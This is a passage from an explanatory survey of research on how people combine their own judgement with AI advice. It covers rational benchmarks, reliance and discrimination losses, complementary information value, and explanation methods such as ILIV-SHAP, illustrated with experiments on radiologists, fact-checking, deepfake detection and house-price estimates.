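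Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the results and reached a different diagnosis. People with AI advice outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but they had covered only a small part of the distance from R0 to R, which left considerable headroom. They followed the AI more often than the rational agent would, but this accounted for very little of the headroom, nearly all of which was discrimination loss.

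Moderate over-reliance usually lowers performance only slightly when the person and the AI are equally good. Suppose that across all disagreements, the AI's expected advantage over the person is spread evenly between −1 and +1 points. The rational agent follows the AI in the half of cases where the advantage is positive, and gains 0.25 points per disagreement compared with always or never following the AI. An agent that has to follow the AI in 60% of cases adds those where the AI is only slightly worse, and still gains 0.24. Someone who follows the AI in a random 60% of cases gains nothing. Over-reliance accounts for 4% of the 0.25 points this person misses, and poor discrimination between good and bad advice accounts for the other 96%.

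The question format may further shrink the reliance loss in the main figures, because with four options the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. An agent that effectively knows the answers can place its excess reliance on those questions without losing anything. However, Guo and colleagues report that discrimination loss still dominates when they group the signals, which makes the finding more credible. These participants would therefore have gained very little from general warnings against trusting the AI, and needed help working out which of its answers to doubt.

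#### Answering before seeing the advice

In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked online participants to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, based on profiles giving each defendant's demographics, current charge and criminal history. One group saw the AI's prediction together with the profile. The other group predicted first, then saw the AI's prediction and could revise their own. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups.

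Guo and colleagues find that, measured against the baseline and the benchmark, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice did better than those who did not. Their reliance loss was lower, though their discrimination loss was slightly higher. Committing to an answer first may therefore keep people closer to the right overall level of reliance without helping them tell good advice from bad.

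The evidence for this is weak. The appendix text reverses the result for reliance loss, and the group that saw the AI's prediction immediately gave no independent first answers from which to calculate reliance.

Participants gave both a probability of re-arrest and a yes-or-no prediction, and Guo and colleagues conclude that participants did better on the probabilities. This result is hard to avoid because both kinds of answer are scored as 1 − (a − θ)², where a is the answer (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") and θ is 1 if the defendant is re-arrested and 0 if not. Someone who correctly believes that the chance is 30% can expect 0.79 points for answering "30%" but only 0.70 for answering "no". A more informative result is that people with advice beat people without it on the probability task but only matched them on the yes-or-no task.

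### Radiologists compared with Bayes' rule

The participants in these three experiments were crowdworkers with little at stake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026; earlier version 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford's hospital and gave a probability for each possible abnormality. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, both or neither.

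The AI was CheXpert, an academic image classifier from 2019 that uses only the X-ray. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers averaged the opinions of five experienced chest radiologists and treated the average as the correct answer. The main analysis covers two broad categories, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

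Radiologists might remember a patient they had already seen, so the researchers combined three designs:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients once each, with 15 patients in each of the four conditions.
- 33 radiologists read 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

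#### What the advice did

The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a random patient with the abnormality gets a higher probability than a random patient without it. The AI scored 0.85, which was better than 78% of the radiologists. To estimate an upper limit on accuracy, the researchers used a logistic regression to combine the AI's prediction with the radiologist's. The combined prediction scored 0.88, better than 86% of the radiologists.

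14% of the radiologists beat this ceiling without AI, so it is probably too low for the best of them. The regression gives every radiologist's opinion the same weight, whereas an ideal agent would account for each one's skill.

Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but it did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and less accurate when the AI was unsure. Clinical history, by contrast, brought the radiologists 4% closer to the correct answers. The five experts had also read the history, which may explain part of that gain.

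#### Two errors in updating

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with Bayes' rule by working in log-odds. A Bayesian's belief after seeing the AI is

log-odds with AI = log-odds without AI + update,

where the update reflects only what the AI's prediction adds to the radiologist's own information. The researchers took the first term on the right from each radiologist's reading of the same patient without AI. They estimated the update with gradient-boosted trees. Finally, they estimated how much weight radiologists gave each term. A Bayesian gives both a weight of 1.

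In the best-fitting model of their decisions, radiologists gave their own opinion a weight of 0.88 and the AI's update a weight of only 0.26. They also used the wrong update because they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

Underweighting the AI could not by itself have made the advice harmful. A radiologist who moves only part of the way towards the right probability may keep a decision she should change, but any change she does make is one the Bayesian would also make. Treating the AI as independent is more dangerous because it can move her estimate in the wrong direction.

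Suppose that an abnormality occurs in 10% of patients. A radiologist thinks that this patient has a 60% chance of having it, and the AI puts the chance at 30%. The AI's estimate is based on the same image and is lower than hers, so she should probably lower her own. But if she treats it as separate evidence, it counts in favour of the abnormality, because 30% is three times the usual rate. With the weights above, she moves from 60% to 67%. In the data, radiologists also raised their estimates on average when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, while a Bayesian would have lowered them.

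The researchers sorted the readings by what would happen if the radiologist treated the AI as independent. They then compared how the advice affected the radiologists with how it would affect a Bayesian. Error is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the correct answer, so a negative change is an improvement.

| Update if the AI is treated as independent | Share of readings | Change in radiologists' error | Change in a Bayesian's error |
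|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, and no larger than it should be | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, but too large | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

With the rows weighted by their shares, the advice would have cut a Bayesian's error by about 0.077, roughly a third of the radiologists' average error of 0.22. The radiologists' actual error barely changed, so on average they gained none of the value the AI's predictions offered.

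Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, so a more accurate probability estimate can increase it. If the true chance is 40%, a radiologist who corrects her estimate from 10% to 40% raises her expected error from 0.42 to 0.48. A rise in error therefore doesn't prove that she misused the advice. The comparison with the Bayesian is stronger evidence of misuse, because the Bayesian's absolute error falls in all three groups.

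The benchmark also measures agreement with five experts, who could all make the same mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues found similar effects under several other definitions of the correct answer, including one limited to cases where the experts' average was clearly on one side of 50%. All of these definitions still rely on radiologists' opinions.

#### When to withhold the advice

Because the advice sometimes did harm, Agarwal and colleagues calculated which arrangement, given the AI's prediction, would minimize the combined cost of errors and radiologists' time. They found that the AI should decide the cases where it is confident and radiologists should decide most of the others without seeing its prediction. For airspace opacity, radiologists would take part in only 51% of cases even if missing the condition were extremely costly.

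*Beyond AI advice* analyses another way to keep the two opinions separate. A person and an AI answer independently, and a second person decides when they disagree. If all three are right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, the final answer is right 89.6% of the time, and the second person is needed in 32% of cases. This method can exceed the R of one person with one AI because the second person brings new information.

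### Advice from language models

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, calculated a similar ceiling for advice from GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model when they ran the experiment in mid-2024. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and for each statement they saw a probability that it was true, which the researchers derived from GPT-4o's output and calibrated against the correct answers.

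The accuracy figures for the AI alone and for people with advice on every statement come directly from the first stage. The researchers then used the results to predict the accuracy of several other arrangements.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without advice | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People with advice on every statement | 73.5% |
| AI when it is confident, otherwise people without advice | 74.8% |
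| AI when it is confident, otherwise people with advice | 75.1% |

A second stage with new participants tested these predictions for the arrangements that involve people. It also tested a simplified form of advice. The actual accuracies were all within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions.

People with advice performed almost exactly as well as the AI, but they did not simply copy it. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, copying it would have been no better than guessing, yet people were right 62% of the time. When its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it, and these losses cancelled out their gains elsewhere.

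The researchers estimated the ceiling on accuracy by comparing people who had advice with a classifier that made the best use of the AI's probabilities and people's own assessments. They attribute at least 7.7% of people's wrong answers to mistakes in combining the two. Since 26.5% of first-stage answers were wrong, avoiding those mistakes would raise accuracy by about two percentage points. The best arrangement in the table almost reaches the ceiling. Once the AI handles the statements it is confident about, showing people its probability for the rest adds only 0.3 points.

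#### Why people under-respond

The fact-checkers and the radiologists both responded too weakly to the AI, but apparently for different reasons. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight, while the fact-checkers gave them about the right weight but were overconfident in their own information. Of the statements the fact-checkers called definitely false, 29% were true. Feedback on their own accuracy would therefore address the problem more directly than further evidence of the AI's accuracy.

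Evidence about the AI may not help people much. In Kovach and colleagues' experiment on guessing ages from photographs, the AI's advice was either "over 21" or "under 21". Some participants also learned how often it gave each answer for people who were actually over or under 21. This information did not change the patterns in how participants revised their beliefs. Kovach and colleagues suggest that people may need to know how reliable the AI is on the particular case, or how its information overlaps with theirs.

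Advice can also change how much information people gather. The fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the probability at 50%. This affects the benchmark because R is calculated from the information people have. If advice makes people search less and the researcher measures their information afterwards, both R and people's own score fall, and the headroom doesn't include the loss. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that the drop in effort only slightly reduced the quality of people's information.

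#### Better models and advice in words

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, now an old model. The best arrangement would still leave some statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The researchers recruited no new participants for this estimate and assumed that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they had responded to the same probability from GPT-4o.

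Chat assistants usually give advice in words, which may be vaguer than a probability. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) defines a rational benchmark for such advice. It treats a style of wording as a rule that turns the AI's information into a sentence, and the rational agent sees only that sentence. Wording is a form of garbling, so the agent cannot score higher with the sentence than with the information behind it.

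Suppose an assistant calls a claim "likely" whether its probability is 60% or 90%, and the two are equally common. Acting on a true claim gains 1 point, acting on a false one loses 3, and doing nothing scores 0. An agent that sees the probabilities acts only on the 90% claims and averages 0.3 points per claim. An agent that sees only "likely" knows the chance is 75% on average, so it averages 0 whether or not it acts. A person who scores 0 after reading "likely" therefore has no headroom and could improve only with better wording, while a person who scores 0 after seeing the probabilities has 0.3 points of headroom, and clearer wording would not help.

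## Measuring which information people leave unused

A hospital that wants better decisions from its physicians needs to know whether they are missing something in the X-ray, the blood test or the AI's risk score. Neither the headroom nor its parts show this. In their 2025 paper on combining the information of people and AI, Guo and colleagues show the rational agent a person's decisions, then calculate how much each further signal would raise its score. For decisions D and a signal V, the complementary information value is

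R(D and V) − R(D),

where R(·) is the agent's expected score when it sees only what is in the brackets.

The method assumes that people's decisions vary with any information they use. If a physician uses a blood test, she will order more biopsies when the result is abnormal, so an agent that sees only her orders can infer something about the result. If she orders the same biopsies whatever the result, the agent can infer nothing about it from her orders, and seeing the result could raise the agent's score.

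In the salting problem, an agent that sees the decisions of a person who salts only when the spread is 5 degrees scores −6.09. If it also sees the forecast, it scores −5.69, so the forecast's complementary information value is 0.40 points a night. All of this gain comes from the 4-degree nights, when the agent would salt and the person does not.

R(D) is the same quantity as the calibrated score C, so if V includes all the information behind the decisions, the complementary information value is the belief loss, R − C. A researcher can also calculate this value for one signal at a time, and for any decision-maker. In the 100 cases, adding the AI's answers to the person's first answers raises the agent's score from 74 to 82, so the AI's answers have a complementary value of 8 points. Adding the person's answers to the AI's leaves the score at 82, so the person's answers have a complementary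 value of zero.

### Interpreting small and large values

According to Guo and colleagues, a signal may add little value beyond people's decisions because it is nearly useless for the decision or because the decisions already reflect it. Comparing this added value with R(V) − R0, the signal's value on its own, helps distinguish the two cases. If a signal is worth a lot alone but adds little beyond the decisions, people have either used it already or got the same information elsewhere. For example, a physician who never opens the blood test may learn the same thing from the patient's breathing.

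A small complementary value doesn't show that someone decides well. The person who has the payoffs backwards has 5.78 points of headroom, but the forecast has no complementary value for them because the rational agent can already infer everything it needs from their actions.

A large value means the person could in theory gain by using the signal, but it doesn't prove that they overlooked it. As with belief loss, the value can be large because yes-or-no decisions hide what people understood, so the method works better when people give probabilities or numerical estimates.

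### Information that would not change the decision

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) warn in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that knowledge that a person has and the AI lacks is valuable only if it could change the best action.

Suppose an AI estimates that a patient has a 30% chance of disease, and a radiologist's opinion would change this to 10% or 50% with equal probability. If treatment is worthwhile above 5%, the patient should be treated either way, so the radiologist's opinion doesn't improve the decision. If the threshold is 20%, the opinion could prevent a needless treatment. With a gain of 0.8 for treating a sick patient and a loss of 0.2 for treating a healthy one, using the opinion raises the expected score from 0.10 to 0.15.

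Shah and colleagues prove that the decision value of consulting someone equals the expected loss from sticking with the AI's preferred action after hearing their opinion. They measured this value for five radiologists, five conditions and 500 chest X-rays, treating the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth. With a threshold of 50%, decision value tended to be higher in cases where the radiologist's reading improved the predicted probability more, and this held for all 25 pairs of radiologist and condition. With a threshold of 83%, 18 of the 25 pairs had no decision value in any case. Even among the tenth of cases where radiologist and AI disagreed most, 97.4% had no decision value.

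The difference affects which cases a hospital should send for review. With a threshold of 50% and enough staff to review 10% of cases, choosing the cases with the highest expected decision value raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. Choosing those where the radiologist was expected to add the most predictive information raised it by 4.6 points, only slightly more than choosing at random, which raised it by 3.9.

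Shah and colleagues count Guo and colleagues' method among those that measure predictive information instead of decision value. This criticism is unfair to the method as defined, because R depends on the payoffs, and a signal that never changes the best action adds nothing to R. But it does apply when a researcher studies a choice between two actions using the quadratic score, which rewards any improvement in a stated probability. Guo and colleagues use that score in their deepfake and X-ray analyses.

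### Signals that are useful only together

Valuing each signal separately can miss signals that are useful only in combination. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that amounts to guessing whether two coin tosses differ. Seeing one toss doesn't help, but seeing both gives the answer.

The same thing can happen with AI advice. In the 100 cases, the person's answers add nothing to the AI's answers. Suppose the AI is also unsure in 20 of the 70 agreements, and right in 18 of them. Its unsure answers are then right 21 times out of 30, so an agent that can't see the person's answers has no reason to reverse them, and the confidence display adds nothing on its own either. But adding both together raises the score from 82 to 86.

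Guo and colleagues divide these four points using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for splitting a joint gain. It adds the signals in every possible order, records how much each one raises the score, and averages those increases for each signal. In either order, the first signal adds nothing and the second adds four points, so each has a Shapley value of 2.

### The value of a signal in a single case

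The complementary information value is an average over all cases. A physician looking at one patient would want to know whether the AI's prediction is worth her attention now. Guo and colleagues therefore define a single-case version, which averages only over cases with the same signal v:

E[ S(a*(v′, D), θ) | v ] − E[ S(a*(D), θ) | v ].

Here a*(D) is the agent's best action when it sees only the person's decision, and a*(v′, D) is its best action when it also believes that the signal is v′. Normally v′ is the true signal v, but the definition allows the agent to be misinformed.

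The person who salts every night gives the agent no information, so without the forecast the agent never salts. The forecast's single-case value is therefore what the agent saves by salting, which is 7.46 points at 5 degrees and 1.62 at 4 degrees. It is zero on the two safer kinds of night, when the agent doesn't salt even with the forecast. The average over the four forecasts is 2.27 points, which is the whole value of information.

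If the agent believes that the spread is 5 degrees when it is really 2, it salts unnecessarily and scores −9.94 instead of −0.62, so the wrong forecast has a value of −9.32. But if it believes the spread is 4 degrees when it is really 5, it loses nothing, because it would salt in either case. Guo and colleagues use these misinformed values to calculate how much each feature contributes to a prediction's value.

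### From values to explanations

SHAP is a common way to explain a model's prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, basing it on the Shapley value. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the features of the case one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. A feature's contribution is its average effect over every order in which the features could be revealed, and the contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. For a house, SHAP might show that the living area added $30,000 to the predicted price and the age of the building took off $10,000.

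SHAP shows what moved the AI's prediction, whether or not the person had already taken it into account. Guo and colleagues designed a variant, ILIV-SHAP, to highlight what the prediction could add to the person's own judgement. It works as follows:

1. Take some of the features and calculate the model's average prediction given only those.
2. Calculate the single-case value for an agent that mistakes this partial prediction for the AI's real one and also sees the person's decision.
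3. Add another feature and record the change in value.
4. Average each feature's changes over every order.

A feature therefore scores highly if leaving it out would have misled the agent. A high-scoring feature does not necessarily tell the person anything new.

Suppose the average house is worth $160,000, and living area and quality of finish raise or lower the price independently. An AI uses both and is always right, while a person judges the area perfectly but ignores the finish. For one house, the area adds $30,000 and the finish adds $10,000, so the person guesses $190,000 and the AI predicts $200,000. The person only needs to be told about the finish. But the agent trusts any prediction it believes to be the AI's, so leaving out the area increases its error more than leaving out the finish, whatever the person guessed. ILIV-SHAP gives the area 12 × 10⁸ and the finish 4 × 10⁸ in squared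 error, the same three-to-one ratio as SHAP. The method can therefore draw attention to a feature the person has already used.

### An experiment with house prices

Guo and colleagues tested the complementary information value and the new explanation with 421 people in the United States. Each participant guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features, then revised the guesses after seeing an AI's predictions. Participants earned larger bonuses for smaller errors.

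The researchers built the complementarity into the task by renaming two of the features, the year of remodelling and the rating of materials and finish, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaling their values, so that people couldn't tell what the features meant. One AI used all six features, with noise added to reduce its accuracy, and the other used only the four that people could understand.

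| | Six-feature AI | Four-feature AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone | 14.30% | 14.51% |
| Complementary value in squared error | 6.5 × 10⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁸ |
| Complementary value in percentage error | 4.61 points | 2.00 points |

The two AIs would look interchangeable in a comparison of accuracy, although the first could add much more to what people already knew. Within each group, some people saw only the prediction, some also saw SHAP values, and some saw SHAP values with highlights on the features that ILIV-SHAP scored above 7.5 × 10⁸. The next table shows the drop in average error in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

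| Explanation | Six-feature AI | Four-feature AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 (5.50 to 6.42) | 6.33 (5.90 to 6.76) |
| SHAP | 5.88 (5.47 to 6.28) | 6.22 (5.71 to 6.72) |
| SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights | 6.94 (6.50 to 7.38) | 5.31 (4.80 to 5.83) |
| All groups | 6.24 (5.99 to 6.50) | 5.96 (5.68 to 6.24) |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the AI with more complementary information helped people more, but the evidence for this is poor. The overall difference of 0.28 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.555 after correction for multiple tests), and it comes entirely from the people who saw the highlights. In the other two groups, the four-feature AI helped slightly more.

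The highlights helped people who used the six-feature AI, lowering their error by about one point more than SHAP alone did. With the four-feature AI, the highlights made people do worse by a similar amount. Averaged over both AIs, people improved almost exactly as much with the highlights as with no explanation. The significance tests treat each person's 12 revisions as independent, so they probably overstate the certainty of the results.

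One possible reason for the harm is that the four-feature AI's highlights could only fall on features people already understood. Highlighting the living area may have led people to count it twice. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, but it suggests checking that an AI has enough complementary information before adding highlights to its predictions.

People's errors also fell by more than the complementary values of 4.61 and 2.00 points. This can happen because the complementary value is measured from R(D), the best score an agent could get from people's guesses, and people actually scored lower. If someone always guesses 20% too low, an agent that knows this can correct the guesses without any AI. If the estimates are right, about four of the six points people gained with the four-feature AI came from correcting errors of this kind. This would also explain why an AI with little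 new information could help as much as one with more.

### What people miss in deepfakes

In the house-price experiment, the researchers knew in advance which features people could not use. They also applied the method to deepfake detection, where they did not know this. In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge whether videos were real or manipulated by AI, then showed them a computer vision model's prediction and let them revise their answers. According to *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), people alone were right 66% of the time, the model alone 65%, and people with the model 73%.

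Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data using the quadratic score. Their signals were people's judgements before and after the advice, the model's predictions, and seven features that the original researchers had labelled by hand, such as blurriness, darkness and a flickering face. They then calculated how much of the signals' combined value an agent could get from each set of judgements.

| What the agent sees | Share of the available information value |
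|---|---|
| People's judgements alone | About 15% |
| People's judgements after seeing the AI's prediction | About 30% |
| The AI's predictions | About 65% |

Two sources can be equally accurate and still differ in how much information they hold, which may explain the gap between people and the AI, whose accuracy was about the same. Suppose one source is right 65% of the time, with no indication of which answers are right. Another is certain and correct in 30% of cases and guesses in the rest, so it is also right 65% of the time. Under the quadratic score, the second is worth over three times as much (0.075 against 0.0225), because the agent knows when to trust it. The AI's 65% accuracy was also measured on 4,000 held-out videos, so the model may have performed differently on the ones that people saw.

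The shares are relative to the signals the researchers recorded. People watched whole videos, which contain much more than seven yes-or-no features, so they may have had more information than the analysis assumes.

A flickering face had high complementary value over people's judgements but low complementary value over the AI's predictions. People could therefore have gained by paying attention to flicker, which the AI's predictions already reflected. The pattern was reversed for the presence of a person with dark skin, and Guo and colleagues infer that people used this feature more than the AI did. However, the method detects only that judgements vary with a feature, so the judgements could reflect something else in those videos.

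Showing people the AI's predictions barely changed the complementary value of any feature, except for a small fall in flicker's. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that people simply relied on the predictions without processing the information in them. But if people had copied the AI, their final judgements would have held the same 65% of the information value as its predictions, and flicker would have added little. Their judgements held 30%, so they seem to have left most of the AI's information unused.

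### What an AI could add to radiologists' reports

The X-ray analysis used records from a large Boston teaching hospital. Guo and colleagues compared their five image models with radiologists' written reports. The models predict whether blood tests will indicate a heart problem. Software had converted the reports into labels such as "positive", "negative" or "uncertain" for each finding.

Every model added at least 20% of the available information value to the reports, and the reports added something to every model. This evidence would give a hospital reason to try combining models with reports. The Vision Transformer's lead over the other models was small.

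The radiologists were describing an image, but the analysis treats them as predicting a blood test result, which nobody had asked them to do. Converting their reports into labels also discards detail. Some of the information that appears to be missing from their judgement may have been in the original text, or in what they would have said if asked about the heart, so the estimate of the AI's complementary value could be too high.

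A physician who knows that a report adds information still needs to know which information. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to identify it. The model takes the report and the image model's prediction, and lists findings that the prediction doesn't reflect. They rewarded it during training for findings that raised the score an ideal decision-maker could reach. On the same heart problem, adding 12 findings to the prediction raised the best achievable accuracy from 81.9% to 83.9%. The most useful single finding, the absence of a collapsed lung, added only about half a percentage point.

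A cardiologist and an internist reviewed six cases between them and judged most of the findings medically sensible. In one case, the cardiologist noticed that the model had missed the patient's history of heart problems. The method discards rare findings because it cannot estimate their value reliably, so it could leave out an important one.

### The value of an explanation

An explanation cannot raise R for an agent that already has the case and the prediction. Any benefit therefore comes from helping people use information they already have. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues propose measuring this benefit with three quantities:

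- Theoretical value: R − R0, the value of the information in the case.
- Human-complementary value: R − R(D), the part of that gain that people's decisions without the explanation do not capture.
- Behavioural value: the average score of people who see the explanation minus that of people who do not.

Measuring the human-complementary value requires a pilot study without explanations. If this value is close to zero, no explanation is likely to help much. The first two values don't depend on which explanation is being tested, so to compare explanations, Guo and colleagues also calculate what an agent could learn from each one, either alone or together with people's decisions.

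They applied these measures to two earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's task of spotting fake hotel reviews, people's own decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value. This large room for improvement fits the gain of about 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13) from showing heat maps rather than only the AI's answer.

In the other experiment, people classified book and beer reviews as positive or negative. Most of the explanations gave the agent almost no information that people's decisions did not already reflect, and their effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to 1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues argue that their measures would have predicted this failure before the study.

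In the hotel review task, heat maps that highlighted random words raised accuracy by 7 points (3 to 10), almost as much as real heat maps did. Random highlighting also made people defer to the more accurate AI, so a positive behavioural value doesn't show that they understood the explanation.

The estimate of the theoretical value also looks too high for this task. Guo and colleagues put the value of people's own decisions at about 0.1, or a fifth of the total, so the total would be about 0.5. Since an agent can always get at least half of yes-or-no questions right, R would have to be close to 100%, compared with the AI's 87%. The figures are rounded, but a benchmark this high suggests that the agent can still recognize individual cases after the reviews are grouped.

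In their biopsy example, the researchers generated the decisions by applying a rule to the radiology reports, rather than collecting them from physicians. The human-complementary value is about 0.12, the same as the theoretical value, which would mean that these decisions captured almost none of the available information.

Another demonstration was an audit of language models, in which the task was to judge from a model's output whether it had learned from toxic online comments. The explanations listed one to five features of the model's internal activity, which the researchers extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into recognizable patterns. An ideal agent gained almost nothing from having more than three features. The actual decision-maker, another language model standing in for people, gained nothing from one or two features, 2 percentage points from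 three, 3 from four and 4 from five. Extra features can evidently help an imperfect decision-maker even when they add almost nothing for an ideal one.

Guo and colleagues suggest why. Someone who perceives the case unclearly may find the explanation easier to read than the case itself. Someone who understands the case but chooses carelessly may use the explanation to judge whether the AI is right. But someone who doesn't know how the features relate to the outcome can't assess an explanation, and can benefit only if it states directly how likely the AI is to be right.

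### Gains that people may be unable to make

All of these values except the behavioural one assume ideal use of the signal. As *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* points out, people may misinterpret a signal or give it the wrong weight, and so gain less than its value. In the bus study, a rational agent could reconstruct the whole forecast from a single predicted time, but no passenger could. A signal can have a large complementary value because people find it just as hard to decode.

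Guo and colleagues used public data from 1,088 participants to compare the complementary value of AI advice with people's actual gains. The participants gave their confidence in yes-or-no answers before and after seeing an AI's confidence. The table gives both quantities in squared error.

| Task | Complementary value of the AI | Fall in people's error | Fall as a share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
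| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 | 33% |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 | 23% |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 | 12% |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 | 37% |

They conclude that the complementary value predicts how much people improve, but it does so only roughly. The AI had more to add on the census task than on the cities task, but people's error fell less than half as much. In every task, people missed most of the possible gain.

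A signal's value can also change once people see it. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) cites research showing that the informativeness of advice doesn't fully measure its usefulness when people adjust what they learn in response. The fact-checkers, for example, spent less time on statements when the AI was certain. Guo and colleagues raise a related problem with their language model. If it keeps pointing out the same finding, physicians may learn to look for it themselves, and the value estimated from their earlier decisions will be out of date.

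The complementary value is therefore most useful for choosing what to test. If flicker has the highest complementary value in deepfake videos, a researcher could teach a random half of the participants to look for it and compare their scores with the other half's.

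## Whether the benchmark assumes knowledge that people lack

The rational agent knows how often each signal occurs with each state, and people usually don't. In the 100-case example, the agent scores 86 because it knows that when the AI is unsure and disagrees with the person, the AI is right only 30% of the time. Someone who sees a "low confidence" label for the first time can't know whether it means 30% or 60%, and at 60% they would do better to follow the AI. Their headroom is real, because they would score higher if they knew, but it may not come from bad reasoning.

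In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, the published version of *Decision Theoretic Foundations*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that researchers can attribute a shortfall to flawed judgement only if participants had enough information for a rational agent to find the best answer. Otherwise participants have to fill in the missing details, and they will do so differently. The researcher then can't tell a bad decision from a good decision about a different problem.

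### What participants need to know

Participants need to know the possible actions and states, and how each combination is scored. They also need enough information to work out how likely each state is after they see the signal. Sometimes the signal gives that probability directly, as the forecast does in the salting problem. If it doesn't, the researcher has to tell participants how common each state is and how the signals relate to it.

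That relationship can be too complicated to describe, for example when an AI uses dozens of features. In that case, Hullman and colleagues suggest showing participants past cases with the right answers. It is then fair to compare participants with an agent that has learned from the same cases, whose score can be lower than R.

In the 100-case example, suppose an agent learns only from practice disagreements and follows whichever party was right more often in them. After ten practice disagreements with a confident AI and ten with an unsure one, it can expect to score 85.4, close to the full benchmark of 86. After only one of each, it can expect 82.4, barely more than the 82 it would get by always following the AI. A participant with so little practice who scores 82 has four points of headroom, but about 3.6 of those points reflect the lack of practice rather than poor use of what they saw.

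Researchers sometimes leave details out of an experiment on purpose, because people making the real decision have to rely on their own experience. Hullman and colleagues reply that participants bring different goals and beliefs to an experiment than they would to the real decision, so vagueness doesn't make their behaviour more realistic. Vagueness also means that only participants whose beliefs match the researcher's can score well. If people's own knowledge matters, the researcher can collect their first answers and give them to the rational agent as a signal, as Guo and colleagues do.

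#### The flight-booking example

Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment in which people decide whether to book each of 20 flights. They see the flight's details, an AI's prediction of whether it will be late, and a percentage described as the model's confidence. They start with $10 and lose 50 cents whenever they book a late flight or turn down a punctual one. The experimenters tell participants that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are late. Participants who also see explanations follow wrong advice more often than those who don't see them, and the experimenters conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

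To decide well, a participant needs to know the probability of a delay. According to Hullman and colleagues, the AI's stated confidence doesn't provide this, because it is the probability that the AI is right given the flight's details, rather than given both the details and the prediction. These two probabilities are equal if the AI always makes the same prediction from the same details. But confidence figures are usually accurate only on average over many flights, and in that case the objection holds.

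Suppose the AI has 80% confidence in its predictions for 100 flights, and 80 of those predictions are right.

| AI's prediction | Flights | Right predictions | Chance of a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| On time | 80 | 72 | 10% |

The confidence figure is correct overall, but a warning with "80% confidence" means only a 40% chance of a delay. Since both errors cost the same, the best decision is to book all 100 flights. A participant who reads the 80% as the chance of a delay will turn down the 20 flights with warnings and lose, on average, 10 cents more on each than by booking it. The researchers would call this over-reliance, although the participant could not have known from the screen that booking was better.

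Stating the confidence separately for each kind of prediction would fix this. Participants would then see the chance of a delay directly and wouldn't need to know how common delays are. Without this change, the experiment can still show that explanations made people follow wrong advice more often, but not that those people should have known better.

#### A task with no best answer

Hullman and colleagues also describe an imaginary study of election forecasts. Participants see a forecast and choose whether to vote, and they earn 25 cents if their candidate wins a simulated election. Voting is free and doesn't affect the simulated result, so neither choice is better. The study's imaginary researchers still conclude that one display leads to better decisions, because turnout among the people who saw it responds more to how close the race is.

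Charging 25 cents to vote would give the task a best answer, which is never to vote. Turnout would then only measure how many people had misunderstood the simulation. A task can therefore pass the test even if researchers learn nothing from it about the behaviour they want to study.

### Four ways to lose points

If participants have enough information, researchers can ask why they fall short. Hullman and colleagues identify a possible loss at each step of a decision. To see how these losses differ, suppose the researchers in the flight study now tell participants that 16% of these flights are late, and that the AI warns about half of the late flights and one in seven of the others. Bayes' rule then gives a 40% chance of a delay after a warning, as in the table above.

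| Source of loss | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior loss | The person starts from the wrong belief | Assumes that half of all flights are late, so a warning seems to mean a 78% chance |
| Receiver loss | The person doesn't take in what the display shows | Misreads "on time" as "late" |
| Updating loss | The person combines the information wrongly | Knows all the figures but puts the chance at 60% |
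| Optimization loss | The person chooses the wrong action for their beliefs | Correctly puts the chance at 40% but refuses to book |
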